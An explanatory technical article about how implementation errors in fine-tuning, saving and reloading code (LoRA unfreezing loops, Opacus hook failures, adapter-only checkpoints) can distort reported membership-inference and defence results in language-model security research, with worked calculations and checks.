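# Implementation errors that change reported results in machine-learning security research

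## How a fine-tuning experiment becomes a security result

Researchers who study the security of language models test, among other things, whether an outsider can find out which texts a model was trained on, whether someone can remove a model's safeguards, and whether a proposed defence prevents either. They often do this by training an existing model further, attacking the result and reporting a number. Several scripts run between the training and the reported number, and any of them can contain an implementation error, meaning code that does something other than what the paper describes.

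Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *SOFT*, presented a defence that paraphrases part of the training data. They reported that it cut the average score of ten privacy attacks on a model fine-tuned on arXiv papers from 0.766 to 0.527, where 0.5 is pure guessing. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, found that the code released with *SOFT* runs those attacks on the model as it was before fine-tuning. The attacks would therefore score near 0.5 whether or not the defence works. It remains unclear how Zhang, Cheng and colleagues obtained the 0.766 for the undefended model.

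### From a base model to a table

A fine-tuning experiment starts from a base model, a pretrained model that someone else has usually built and released. Zhang and colleagues mostly used Llama-3.2-3B, which has about three billion weights. Researchers then choose the training data, which for a privacy experiment means dividing similar texts into members, which are used in training, and non-members, which are left out. MIMIR, the benchmark in the SOFT experiments, splits the Pile, a large public text collection, in this way. Fine-tuning trains the model further on the chosen data, changing its weights so that the member texts become more probable. The training script then saves the weights to disk as a checkpoint.

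After training, a separate script loads the checkpoint, runs an attack on every member and non-member, collects one score per text and condenses the scores into a single measure, which goes into a table. In the paper's repository, *SOFT*, finetune.py does the training and main.py runs the attack. In the documented commands, the only link between the two scripts is a folder path that the user types in as the "target model".

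The paper's main table has 180 such results, from ten attacks, six kinds of text and three versions of the model (base, undefended fine-tuned and defended fine-tuned). An entry such as 0.525 doesn't show which weights were loaded when the attack ran. Any working language model gives a score for any text, so a script that loads the wrong model can finish normally and produce a plausible figure.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

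Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. Take one of them, W, with m rows and n columns. In full fine-tuning the training code may change all m × n entries. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes W and trains two thin matrices instead, whose product the code adds to W. *AILoRA* (2025) gives the usual form, which amounts to:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here W′ is the matrix the fine-tuned model uses. B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns, so BA has the same shape as W. The rank r is much smaller than both m and n. The constant α, which the researchers fix before training, controls how much BA contributes to W′.

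LoRA trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning has 16,777,216 trainable parameters (weights that the training code allows the optimiser to change), while LoRA with r = 16 has 131,072, or 0.8 per cent of that. The proportion is similar for a whole model. Hugging Face, whose training and loading libraries the SOFT code uses, gives an example in its documentation page *LoRA* with 667,493 trainable parameters out of 86.5 million.

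Hugging Face explains that B starts as all zeros by default. BA is then also zero, so W′ equals W and the model behaves exactly like the base model until training moves B away from zero. The trained matrices A and B form the adapter. Researchers can merge it into W by doing the addition once and saving the result, or they can save it alone, which takes far less disk space. An adapter saved alone contains no copy of W, so whoever loads it has to supply the base model and attach the adapter. If the adapter isn't attached, the loaded model is still the base model, with weights W.

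The choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA matters to a privacy result. Zhang and colleagues ran a simple attack on Pythia-6.9B, another open model, using arXiv papers. They reported an AUC (a measure explained below) of 0.530 before fine-tuning, 0.878 after three passes of full fine-tuning and 0.601 after five passes of LoRA. These figures deserve some caution because they come from the same project as the disputed code. But the software company JetBrains describes the same tendency in *Our Research on Membership Inference Attacks and Preventing Privacy Leaks*, and attributes it to LoRA adjusting fewer weights, which leaves the model less capacity to store the fine details of its training texts. How much less depends on the rank, the amount of data, the number of passes and the task. A study that claims to use full fine-tuning but whose code runs something closer to LoRA could therefore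 greatly understate how much full fine-tuning leaks.

### Scoring membership

A membership inference attack is an attempt to tell whether a given text was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a game. One party trains a model on a dataset, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker an example from that dataset or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker may query the model and draw other data from the source, and must guess whether the example was in the dataset. In practice, the attack outputs a score, and a threshold turns the score into a guess.

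The simplest score comes from the loss, the quantity that training reduces. A language model predicts a text token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one, and the loss adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

ℓ(x) = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69, and a token with a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. Training lowers the loss on member texts, so a low loss suggests membership. The attack therefore uses the negative loss, −ℓ(x), as its score, and a higher score means the text is more likely to be a member. This score can mislead, as Zhang and colleagues point out, because a common sentence can have a low loss without having been in the data, and an unusual one can keep a high loss even after training. More elaborate attacks correct for this.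 One divides the loss by another model's loss on the same text, and another divides it by the text's compressed length.

Fine-tuned models are easier to attack than pretrained ones. Pretraining usually goes through an enormous corpus about once, whereas fine-tuning often repeats a small dataset several times. JetBrains attributes the stronger memorisation in fine-tuned models to this difference.

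A toy example shows how scores become a result. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model on texts A, B, C and D and hold back four others. The held-back texts have average per-token scores of −2.0, −2.6, −2.9 and −3.4, which, for simplicity, are the same in the base and fine-tuned models. The members, A to D, score as follows:

| Member | Score, fine-tuned model | Non-members below it | Score, base model | Non-members below it |
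|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.2 | 4 | −2.7 | 2 |
| B | −1.9 | 4 | −2.2 | 3 |
| C | −2.3 | 3 | −2.8 | 2 |
| D | −3.1 | 1 | −3.3 | 1 |

The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member, with ties counted as half. Four members and four non-members make 16 pairs. With the fine-tuned model, the member scores higher in 12 of them, so the AUC is 12/16, or 0.75. With the base model, the member scores higher in 8, so the AUC is 0.5, which is chance. If the code used the loss as the score instead of the negative loss, every comparison would reverse and the AUC of 0.75 would become 0.25.

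AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that no attacker would use. Security researchers therefore also report the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. They set the threshold so that only a chosen share of non-members is wrongly classified as members, then measure the share of members correctly classified. In the toy example, a threshold just above −2.0 classifies A and B as members but no non-members, for a true-positive rate of 50 per cent at a false-positive rate of zero. Lowering the threshold until one of the four non-members is misclassified also catches C. With only four non-members, the false-positive rate can change only in steps of 25 per cent. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, which is common in the literature, researchers need at least 1,000 non-members to allow one false positive.

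The two measures can give very different results. Carlini and colleagues ran the loss attack on an image classifier. It guessed right 60 per cent of the time on a balanced set, but identified no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. They also describe a hypothetical attack that identifies 0.1 per cent of users with certainty and guesses blindly about everyone else. Its AUC would be barely above chance, even though it completely breaches those users' privacy. *LeakBoost* (2026), a later attack paper, accordingly treats AUC as a supplement. Zhang and colleagues report both measures. For the loss attack on arXiv papers, at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the true-positive rate was 13.1 per cent without the defence, 0.6 per cent with it, and 0.2 per cent on the base model.

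Attacks on a model's behaviour are measured by the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wants. If researchers send 200 harmful requests to a model and it complies with 74, the rate is 37 per cent. A person or a program has to decide what counts as complying. Authors sometimes use the same phrase for membership inference, as Zhang and colleagues do when they treat a lower AUC as a lower attack success rate. The scales differ, because an attack with an AUC of 0.5 does no better than guessing, while one with a success rate of 0.5 works half the time.

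### Wrong code, wrong design and chance

Code that does exactly what a paper describes can still produce a misleading number if the experiment's design is flawed. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark for membership inference, takes its members from Wikipedia text written before 2017 and its non-members from text written after 2023. An attack can score well on it by detecting signs of when a text was written. Earlier papers reported AUCs as high as 0.98 for pretrained models, and later analyses attributed these high scores to the time gap in WikiMIA.

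In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such mismatches matter. They built a benchmark from the open training data of the OLMo 2 models, matching members and non-members in wording throughout, and in text quality and date where the data allowed. A classifier trained on word counts alone, with no access to the model, scored 0.50 on average, so the wording no longer revealed membership. On these matched texts, the best of 18 attacks averaged an AUC of only 0.68. Deliberately mismatching the two groups changed the attacks' AUCs by up to 0.42, more than the 0.24 gap between the defended and undefended models in the SOFT result on arXiv papers.

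Chance also moves results. Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the data and the starting values of A, and the evaluation involves a sample of texts. The SOFT table happens to contain a rough gauge of the noise, since one of its ten "attacks" is a word-count classifier that ignores the model entirely. Its AUC ought to be the same in all three columns. On arXiv papers it nearly is: 0.504, 0.508 and 0.505. On GitHub code the values are 0.701 for the base model, 0.649 for the undefended model and 0.660 for the defended one. If the code follows the description in the paper, that spread of 0.05 cannot come from fine-tuning or from the defence, and a difference of similar size elsewhere in the GitHub column means little. (The level of these values is a warning too. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, a word-count score well above 0.5 points to a mismatch between members and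 non-members.)

Noise, implementation errors and design flaws are detected in different ways. Repeating an experiment with new random choices exposes noise because the result changes. An implementation error can produce much the same wrong result every time. Readers can often find a design flaw by reading the paper closely, as they could with the dates in WikiMIA, but the paper's description of the method won't show that a script loaded the wrong file. Finding that kind of error takes the code, the checkpoint, or a number that is inconsistent with the rest of the paper.

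### Why an error can look like success

Researchers who propose a defence hope for a low attack AUC, but many faults can also produce one. Training may have left the weights unchanged, the loading script may have returned the base model, or the attack may have received the wrong texts or scrambled labels. In each case the scores are no longer related to membership, and the AUC moves towards 0.5. This happens in the base-model column of the toy example, where a researcher who believed the scores came from a defended model would read an AUC of 0.5 as complete protection.

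Even with real figures, it is hard to tell by eye whether a defence removed nearly all of the signal or the evaluation never used the fine-tuned weights. Either would give average AUCs in the range the SOFT table reports. On arXiv papers the average is 0.509 for the base model and 0.527 for the defended model, and on Wikipedia it is 0.502 and 0.537. On GitHub code the defended model's average is lower than the base model's, at 0.607 against 0.628.

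Researchers testing an attack hope for a high score, so the same faults would disappoint them and probably send them looking for a bug. They are more at risk of missing errors that give the attacker more than the paper allows. Some membership attacks, for instance, use a few known members as a reference. If the script draws those from the texts it later scores, the attacker already knows some of the answers and the AUC can rise. Extra attempts against a safeguard can also inflate the result. Suppose a paper allows one try per request and each try works 10 per cent of the time, but a loop in the code makes up to 20 tries and records a success if any of them works. If the tries are independent, the reported attack success rate is about 88 per cent.

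## Selecting which weights are trained, and checking that they changed

Most training scripts in this field use PyTorch, a programming library in which two separate settings control whether an array of weights, such as the matrix W, is trained. The array's requires_grad flag must be on, and the array must be in the list used by the optimiser, the routine that adjusts the weights. After the model computes its loss on a batch of texts, PyTorch works backwards through the calculation and stores a gradient for each array whose flag is on. The gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as each weight rises. The optimiser then moves each array in its list against its gradient.

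The two settings can disagree without causing an error. Scripts often put every array in the list, as in the sample code from *intro to advanced features*, the manual for Opacus, a library for privacy-preserving training. The flag alone then determines which arrays are trained, because the optimiser skips any array that has no gradient. If a script builds the optimiser before attaching a LoRA adapter, the adapter's matrices A and B have their flags on but are missing from the list, so they keep their starting values for the whole run.

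Researchers who use LoRA usually set the flags by calling a wrapper function in PEFT, Hugging Face's library for fine-tuning a small part of a model. The wrapper turns off the flags of the base weights, inserts A and B beside certain matrices and leaves the flags of A and B on. According to Hugging Face's documentation, it picks by default the query and value matrices in each layer's attention block, which relates tokens to one another.

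### A wrapper followed by a loop that unfreezes everything

Two lines of code can undo the wrapper's work:

```
for param in model.parameters():
    param.requires_grad = True
```

Ertan and colleagues found this loop in the SOFT training script, directly after an adapter wrapper with r = 128 and α = 256. The loop marks every parameter in the model as trainable, so the base weights train alongside the adapter.

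When a matrix W is trained along with its adapter BA, changing either can have the same effect, because the model only uses their sum. Suppose training needs to raise one entry of that sum by 1. The loss is the same whether the increase is all in W, all in BA, or split equally between them. The training data therefore cannot determine how the change is divided, which depends instead on the starting values, the optimiser and the learning rate.

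For the first training step the division is easy to work out. Write s for α/r, so that the model uses W′ = W + sBA, and write G for the gradient of the loss with respect to W′. Changing W by some amount changes W′ by the same amount, so the gradient for W is simply G. The chain rule gives the other two:

gradient for B = s G Aᵀ

gradient for A = s Bᵀ G

B starts at zero, so the gradient for A is zero and A stays put. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimiser, subtracts the gradient times a learning rate η. The two contributions to W′ are then:

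from the base weights: −η G

from the adapter: s × (−η s G Aᵀ) × A = −η s² G AᵀA

The factor s appears twice because it scales both B's gradient and the product BA. The remaining factor is AᵀA. The entries of A are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance v, so each diagonal entry of AᵀA is a sum of r squares and averages rv, while the other entries average zero. The adapter therefore contributes, on average, s²rv times as much as the base weights.

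Hugging Face gives the default distribution for A as Kaiming-uniform, whose spread depends on one further parameter. PEFT's code sets that parameter to √5, which makes the entries uniform between −1/√n and 1/√n, with variance 1/(3n), where n is the input width of the matrix. In Llama-3.2-3B the query and value matrices both have an input width of 3,072, so v is 1/9,216. The adapter's expected share is:

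(256/128)² × 128 × 1/9,216 = 0.056

The adapter's update is about 5.6 per cent of the base weight's. The initialisation is worth checking because the same function with its parameter left at zero would make the variance of A six times as large and raise this share to 33 per cent. Printing the variance of a newly created A is enough, and the value should be close to 0.00011.

The figure is an average over random choices of A, and it measures only the part of the adapter's update that points the same way as G. Because of the factor AᵀA, the adapter's update is nonzero along only 128 of the 3,072 input directions, where it is about a third larger than the base weight's update. The norm of the adapter's update (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is about 28 per cent of the norm of the base weight's update. The calculation assumes a single learning rate for all weights and no weight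 decay, which is commonly used to shrink weights slightly at every step. It covers only the first step, because A starts to change once B is no longer zero.

Adam, the optimiser family that Hugging Face's trainer uses by default, changes the result. It divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. On the first step this leaves little more than the sign, so every weight with a non-zero gradient moves by about η. The s in B's gradient cancels, and the adapter's update grows with s instead of s². With the same settings, the norm of the adapter's update is about 24 per cent of the norm of the base weight's update. On later steps A and B both move, so their product can grow faster than W does, and the adapter's share may rise over a long run.

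Ertan and colleagues call the outcome "undefined", neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning. It is neither, but the derivation suggests that the trained model, while still in memory, should behave much like a fully fine-tuned one. The base weights receive the same first update as in full fine-tuning, and the adapter adds a little more in a few directions. In Llama-3.2-3B, the adapters also cover only the query and value matrices, which hold an eighth of each layer's weights. The rest train in full. A script that later kept only the adapter would lose most of what the model had learned.

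A privacy study that described such a run as LoRA would probably report far too much leakage. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that, at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, one attack identified 83 per cent of members after full fine-tuning of GPT-2 on news articles, but only 1.5 per cent after fine-tuning with LoRA. Guessing would identify 1 per cent. *JUMP* (2026) found that leakage also increased with the rank of the adapter in diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The AUC of its stronger attack rose from 0.512 to 0.675 as the rank increased, and reached 0.938 with full fine-tuning.

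*LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching* (2024) gives one theoretical account of the protection, treating A as a random matrix that compresses the gradient into the G AᵀA term above. This account also depends on the base weights W staying frozen, because once the loop unfreezes them, the uncompressed G updates the model as well.

### New tokens and output layers that stay frozen

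The wrapper can also freeze weights that the experiment needs to train. Security researchers sometimes add a new token to a model's vocabulary, for example to mark where a trusted instruction begins. The model represents this token with a new row of numbers, called an embedding, which default LoRA settings leave frozen at its untrained starting value. The adapter can learn to react to that arbitrary value to some extent, so the loss may still fall. The model's ability to produce the token suffers more, because the row that scores it as a possible next word is also untrained. A defence that relies on the token could then look weak because these rows were never trained, which would not be a fair test of the idea.

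PEFT has separate options for these cases. One, trainable_token_indices, trains only the rows of the listed tokens. Another, modules_to_save, trains and saves whole extra parts of the model, such as a classifier's output layer. Many language models, including Llama-3.2-3B, use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. According to Hugging Face, trainable_token_indices keeps these two uses tied. Listing the input embedding under modules_to_save makes PEFT treat them as separate, unless the user also sets ensure_weight_tying. If they are separate, training changes the new token's input embedding but not the weights used to score it as an output.

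A frozen output layer does more damage in a classifier, such as a filter that labels requests as harmful or harmless, because the layer is usually new and starts with random weights. If it stays frozen, the adapter has to adjust the rest of the model to fit those random weights, and the filter may perform poorly for reasons unrelated to its design.

### A privacy library that trained nothing

The Opacus library implements differentially private training, which limits how far any single training example can affect the finished model. A number called ε expresses the limit, with smaller values meaning stricter privacy. At each step the code clips every example's gradient to a maximum norm, adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise and passes the total to the optimiser. Clipping needs a separate gradient for each example, but PyTorch normally keeps only one combined gradient per batch.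 According to Opacus' *guide to grad sampler*, the library wraps the model so that each parameter array also gets an attribute, grad_sample, for the separate gradients. Hooks, small functions that run whenever a layer does, fill it in.

*The DP-LoRA silent corruption* (Imran Ahamed, 2026) describes how a researcher fine-tuned two kinds of model with LoRA at three values of ε in late November 2025, using about 45 hours of GPU time. All six models were unusable, although the logs showed a falling loss, a privacy budget rising as expected and checkpoints saving normally. The researcher became suspicious because the models had failed equally at every ε, when stricter privacy should have reduced performance more. A check then showed that an adapter weight still had its starting value.

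The bug report, issue 820 in the Opacus repository, dates from 19 May 2026 and includes a test of about thirty lines. The test loads GPT-2, adds an adapter, passes the model to Opacus and takes one training step. The largest change in the adapter weights was 0.00000000 with PEFT version 0.18.1 and 0.00010004 with the older version 0.13.2.

The reporter suspected that PEFT had renamed the adapter's arrays and that Opacus could no longer find them. Ahamed, who contributes to Opacus, compared the source code of the two PEFT releases and found the same structure in both. He then ran the test on a laptop without a GPU, using each minor version from 0.13 to 0.18, and the weights moved by 0.00010000 every time. His results differed from the reporter's because of the hardware: the test script moved the data to the GPU but never explicitly moved the model. Iden Kalemaj, who maintains Opacus, suggested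 moving the model first, and with that change version 0.18 also worked on the reporter's GPU.

According to Ahamed, the model moved to the GPU only during its first calculation, after Opacus had attached its hooks, so the hooks stayed on arrays that the model no longer used. The fix is to move the base model to the GPU, add the adapter, switch to training mode, and then call Opacus. The fix's success fits Ahamed's explanation but doesn't prove it. It is also unclear which release between 0.13.2 and 0.18.1 introduced the fault, because the version-by-version search was run on a machine where the fault never appeared. Ahamed added the new order to a tutorial but did not change the library's code, so scripts that use the old order may still fail.

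The weights the test examined changed by exactly zero, which means that neither signal nor noise reached them. This doesn't fit his account, in which Opacus went on adding noise and only the useful part of the gradient was zero. Noise would have moved the weights, and in a working private run it moves even A on the first step. The falling loss is also odd, because if no weight in the model moved, the fall can only have come from differences between batches.

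Opacus sometimes stops with an error instead. In a PyTorch forum thread, *Some linear layers have a valid grad_sample, others don't*, a user describes a layer with no per-example gradients. Opacus raised an error at the optimiser step, so the user lost little time. The researcher with six finished models got no such warning, even though the combination of tools was not unusual. Opacus's package page has advertised a tutorial on using it with LoRA and PEFT since December 2024.

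Conflicts between software versions have long been common in work with pretrained models. Pan, Biswas and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Bugs Found while Reusing Pre-trained Natural Language Processing Models*, classified 984 bugs from the GitHub repositories of popular language models. About a quarter involved interfaces between pieces of software. Of these, incompatible interfaces caused 23 per cent and version problems 16 per cent. The sample contains only bugs that somebody noticed and reported, so it probably undercounts runs that finish normally with a wrong result.

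In a privacy study, if the adapter's weights never change, the attack runs on the base model and gets an AUC near 0.5, which looks reassuring. The formal guarantee holds trivially, since a model that has learned nothing from its training data can't reveal it. An audit that measures only leakage would pass such a model at every ε. The six runs came under suspicion because someone also measured the models' task performance.

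### Counting the trainable parameters

PEFT can print how many parameters have their flag on, and a researcher can work out in advance what that number should be. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, the adapter adds r × (m + n) parameters. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers. In each, the query matrix is 3,072 by 3,072 and the value matrix 1,024 by 3,072. At rank 128 the expected count is:

query: 128 × (3,072 + 3,072) = 786,432

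value: 128 × (1,024 + 3,072) = 524,288

28 layers: 28 × 1,310,720 = 36,700,160

A correct run with the default targets should therefore print:

```
trainable params: 36,700,160 || all params: 3,249,449,984 || trainable%: 1.1294
```

Other set-ups give clearly different counts:

| What has its flag on | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|
| Adapter on query and value matrices | 36,700,160 |
| Adapter on all linear matrices in the layers | 194,510,848 |
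| Whole base model, no adapter | 3,212,749,824 |
| Whole base model plus adapter on query and value | 3,249,449,984 |

After the unfreezing loop, the share printed at the end of the line would be 100 per cent. A paper that claims full fine-tuning should report the third figure. The fourth is 36.7 million higher, which would indicate that the adapter was still in the model.

The count of trainable parameters can also reveal that the output layer is still frozen. Hugging Face's example has 667,493 trainable parameters, split between an adapter and a classifier. The adapter has r = 16 and is applied to the query and value matrices of a model with 12 layers and a width of 768, which gives it 589,824 parameters. The other 77,669 belong to the classifier, which has 101 categories with 769 parameters each. If the script had not listed the classifier as trainable, the printed count would have been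 589,824, which would look just as plausible to anyone who hadn't calculated the expected total.

Readers can check which modules were trained if a paper gives the exact number of trainable parameters. *Which Differences Matter?* (2026), a study of decision models, states that its adapter covers all linear modules of the text decoder at rank 16 and has 16,819,200 trainable parameters. Dividing by 16 gives 1,051,200, which should equal the sum of the input and output widths of all those modules. The word "LoRA" alone is much less informative, because a LoRA adapter can be large. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026), an adapter of rank 2,048 on an eight-billion-parameter model made 25 per cent of the parameters trainable, and the privacy protection weakened as the rank rose.

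However, the count depends only on the flags, so it would have been correct in the broken Opacus runs and would also be correct for an adapter missing from the optimiser's list.

### Measuring the change after one step

Ahamed recommends copying a trainable weight before training, taking one step and comparing the weight with the copy. This check takes about five lines of code and would have caught the Opacus failure. Measuring W, A and B separately also shows which kind of training is happening. The values below are the expected changes for one query matrix of Llama-3.2-3B at rank 128, with Adam, a learning rate of 0.0001 and no weight decay. Each weight that has a gradient moves by about 0.0001, so the norm of the change is about 0.0001 times the square root of the number of those weights.

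| Run | Change in W | Change in A | Change in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA as intended | 0 | 0 | 0.063 |
| LoRA followed by the unfreezing loop | 0.307 | 0 | 0.063 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.307 | no adapter | no adapter |
| Adapter missing from the optimiser's list | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros for A in the first two rows are expected, because A's gradient is zero while B is zero. A researcher who checked only A would wrongly conclude that the run was broken.

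A measured difference of zero can be misleading for other reasons too. Many training schedules start with a learning rate of zero and raise it gradually, so the weights don't change on the first step and the comparison has to be made a few steps later. The script must also save a real copy of the earlier weights. If it only stores a second reference to the same array, it compares the weights with themselves and prints zero even if they changed.

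Rounding can stop a weight from changing during training, so a measured change of zero can reflect a real fault. Researchers often store weights in bfloat16, which has only two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, a typical size for a weight, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart. An update of 0.00001 is too small to reach the next value, so the weight stays the same, and this can happen at every later step. LoRA's matrix B avoids the problem at first because it starts at zero, where bfloat16 values are much closer together. In full fine-tuning, however, many base weights may stay the same even though they are marked as trainable, the optimiser includes them and their gradients are correct.

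## Saving and reloading the trained model

The checks in the last section examine a model that is still in memory, but the attack normally runs later, in another process, on a model that its script rebuilds from files. PyTorch keeps a model's weights in a state dict, a table that pairs the name of each array (its key) with its values. Saving writes some or all of this table to disk. Loading builds a model with the right structure and copies in the arrays whose keys match. Even after a successful training run, trained weights can be lost if the save call leaves arrays out or the loader fails to restore them.

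### What a save call writes

Most scripts save the trained model by calling save_pretrained. For an ordinary model in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running language models, this function writes every weight and a config.json file that describes the model's structure.

The same call on a PEFT-wrapped model saves the adapter but not the base model's weights. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*, it writes three files: adapter_model.safetensors with the adapter's weights, adapter_config.json with its settings and usually the base model's name, and a README. Any module the researcher has listed under modules_to_save also goes into the adapter file. For BERT, the full weights take about 420 MB, while an adapter of the very small IA³ type takes about 260 KB.

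A script can save only the adapter even if it doesn't use the PEFT wrapper. In 2023 Hugging Face gave Transformers models their own add_adapter method. In the code for that change, *Peft integration alternative design*, save_pretrained saves only the adapter if the model has one, and skips config.json. It logs a message about this, but Transformers hides messages at that level by default. The checkpoints that Hugging Face's Trainer writes during a run also contain only the adapter, according to Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*.

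Researchers who want a self-contained checkpoint can call merge_and_unload, which merges the adapter into the base weights and returns an ordinary model. A reply in the forum thread *Config.json is not saving after finetuning Llama 2* recommends this, since saving the merged model writes both the full weights and config.json. PEFT also has an unload function, which removes the adapter without merging it. A script that calls unload by mistake saves a full-size checkpoint that loads without a warning but contains the original weights in every matrix the adapter was meant to change.

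### Trained weights that never reach the disk

PEFT saves only the adapter's arrays, even if other arrays have requires_grad on. After the unfreezing loop from the last section, it would save the 36.7 million adapter weights but not the changes to 3.2 billion base weights. The reloaded model would combine the adapter with the original W and lack most of what training had changed, so a membership inference attack would probably find far less in it than in the model still in memory.

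If a researcher unfreezes an output layer by hand instead of listing it under `modules_to_save`, the layer trains normally, but PEFT doesn't save it. Reloading a language model then restores the base model's output layer. A classifier's output layer usually has no counterpart in the base model, so it gets new random weights.

PEFT's save function has a setting for embeddings called save_embedding_layers, which is "auto" by default in Hugging Face's *peft model*, the source file for the wrapper. On "auto", PEFT saves the embeddings if the adapter targets them or the vocabulary has changed size, which it checks against the base model's published configuration. A PEFT contributor found that when the base model was in a local folder, PEFT could not find this configuration and treated the vocabulary as unchanged. Llama 3 models come with reserved tokens that have no assigned use. If a researcher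 uses one of these as a marker and unfreezes the embeddings by hand, the vocabulary stays the same size, so "auto" does not save the new values.

Llama-3.2-3B has tied weights, meaning it uses the same matrix for input and output. If training splits this matrix into two copies that differ, the model's configuration may still describe them as one. A loader that follows the configuration can then use the input copy for both and discard the trained output copy.

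Large models often train on several GPUs, and some methods, such as DeepSpeed's ZeRO-3, give each GPU only a slice of every array. A script that uses ZeRO-3 has to gather the slices before it saves. If it saves one process's state dict without gathering them, the file can contain empty placeholders instead of weights. Hugging Face's Trainer gathers the slices, and for a PEFT model it also has DeepSpeed leave frozen weights out of its checkpoints. DeepSpeed identifies frozen weights by their flags, so its checkpoints should still include the base weights after the unfreezing loop, even though the adapter file from the same run omits them. A researcher who notices the problem early enough may be able to recover the trained model from those checkpoints.

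Sometimes even the adapter is lost. In the forum thread *Different results from checkpoint evaluation when loading fine-tuned LLM model*, a user reported training a Llama classifier with LoRA to 93 per cent accuracy on the validation data, then getting 55 per cent on the same data after reloading it. The task had two classes, so this was little better than chance. The training script included lines, also found in the alpaca-lora repository, that replaced the model's state_dict function with one that returned only the adapter's weights. Another user had fixed a similar problem by removing those lines, and a third reported checkpoint files that never changed during training and had a size of 443, presumably bytes.

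The likely cause is that the code filtered the weights twice. In memory, the adapter's keys include its name, which is "default" unless the researcher chooses another. PEFT selects the adapter's arrays by this name, then removes the name from the keys it returns. If the replacement function has already removed the name, PEFT's save function finds no matching keys and writes an empty file.

Hugging Face explains that PEFT saves an adapter with a name other than "default" in a subfolder with that name. If a researcher saves an adapter named "defended" to a folder that still holds a default adapter from an earlier run, a script that loads from the main folder will load the old adapter, and the loading will look normal.

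### File sizes for Llama-3.2-3B

A file's size is a quick check on what a script has saved. A rank-128 adapter on the query and value matrices has 36,700,160 weights, as calculated in the last section. In 16-bit precision each weight takes two bytes, so the adapter file should be 73,400,320 bytes, or about 73 MB.

The configuration determines the size of the whole model. It specifies a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, a width of 3,072, and 28 layers, each with a feed-forward block of inner width 8,192.

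embeddings: 128,256 × 3,072 = 394,002,432

attention, per layer: 2 × 3,072 × 3,072 + 2 × 1,024 × 3,072 = 25,165,824

feed-forward, per layer: 3 × 3,072 × 8,192 = 75,497,472

normalisation, per layer: 2 × 3,072 = 6,144

28 layers: 28 × 100,669,440 = 2,818,744,320

final normalisation: 3,072

The total, with the tied embedding matrix counted once, is 3,212,749,824 weights, or 6.43 GB in 16-bit precision.

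| What the script saved | Weights | 16-bit | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter on query and value matrices | 36,700,160 | 73 MB | 147 MB |
| The same adapter and the embedding matrix | 430,702,592 | 861 MB | 1.72 GB |
| Full model | 3,212,749,824 | 6.43 GB | 12.85 GB |
| Full model and unmerged adapter | 3,249,449,984 | 6.50 GB | 13.00 GB |
| Full model with a separate output matrix | 3,606,752,256 | 7.21 GB | 14.43 GB |

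Real files are slightly larger because they also store the keys. An adapter file of 147 MB can also be correct, because PEFT often keeps adapter weights in 32-bit precision when the base model is in 16-bit. Some tools count a megabyte as 1,048,576 bytes and show the 73 MB file as 70 MB.

If a paper reports full fine-tuning of this model but its checkpoint is 73 MB, the checkpoint can't contain all the trained weights. A 6.43 GB checkpoint is weaker evidence that the trained weights were saved, because an untouched copy of the base model is the same size. Similarly, an adapter whose matrix B is still all zeros is the same size as a trained one.

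### What the loader does with an adapter folder

Most scripts load a text-generating model with AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained, which accepts a local folder or the name of a model on the Hub, Hugging Face's public model collection. The function originally needed a config.json file, which an adapter folder doesn't have, so it stopped with an error when given one of these folders. The forum thread *Trouble Loading a Fine-Tuned Model Locally After Training on HF* describes this error as a common complaint.

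The 2023 change made the function also look for adapter_config.json. If it finds this file, it reads the base model's name from it, loads that model and attaches the adapter. Hugging Face's *Load adapters with PEFT* documents this behaviour for Transformers 4.33.2, and the current documentation describes it too. The function only looks for the file if PEFT is installed, and a PEFT version that is too old causes an error.

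Until early 2026, the function always loaded the base model named in adapter_config.json, even if the folder contained a full model. The user in *Issues loading this model in offline mode* had such a folder. The function ignored the local weights and tried to download Hermes-2-Pro-Llama-3-8B from the Hub. It stopped with an error only because the user had disabled downloads; otherwise it would have loaded the Hub's copy of the base model.

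In early 2026, Gabe Goodhart of IBM changed this rule with the fix *Load model with co-located adapter from local path*. The loader now keeps a local folder's own model if the folder has a config.json. The table is derived from the 2023 code and a 2026 copy of *auto factory*, the Hugging Face source file that contains the loader. "Named base" means the model named in adapter_config.json.

| Local folder contains | No PEFT, or Transformers from before the 2023 change | With PEFT, 2023 to early 2026 | With PEFT, after the 2026 fix |
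|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter only | Stops: no config.json | Named base and adapter | Named base and adapter |
| Adapter and a full model | Folder's full model alone | Named base and adapter | Folder's full model and adapter |
| Adapter and config.json, but no full weights | Stops: no weights file | Named base and adapter | Probably stops: no weights file |

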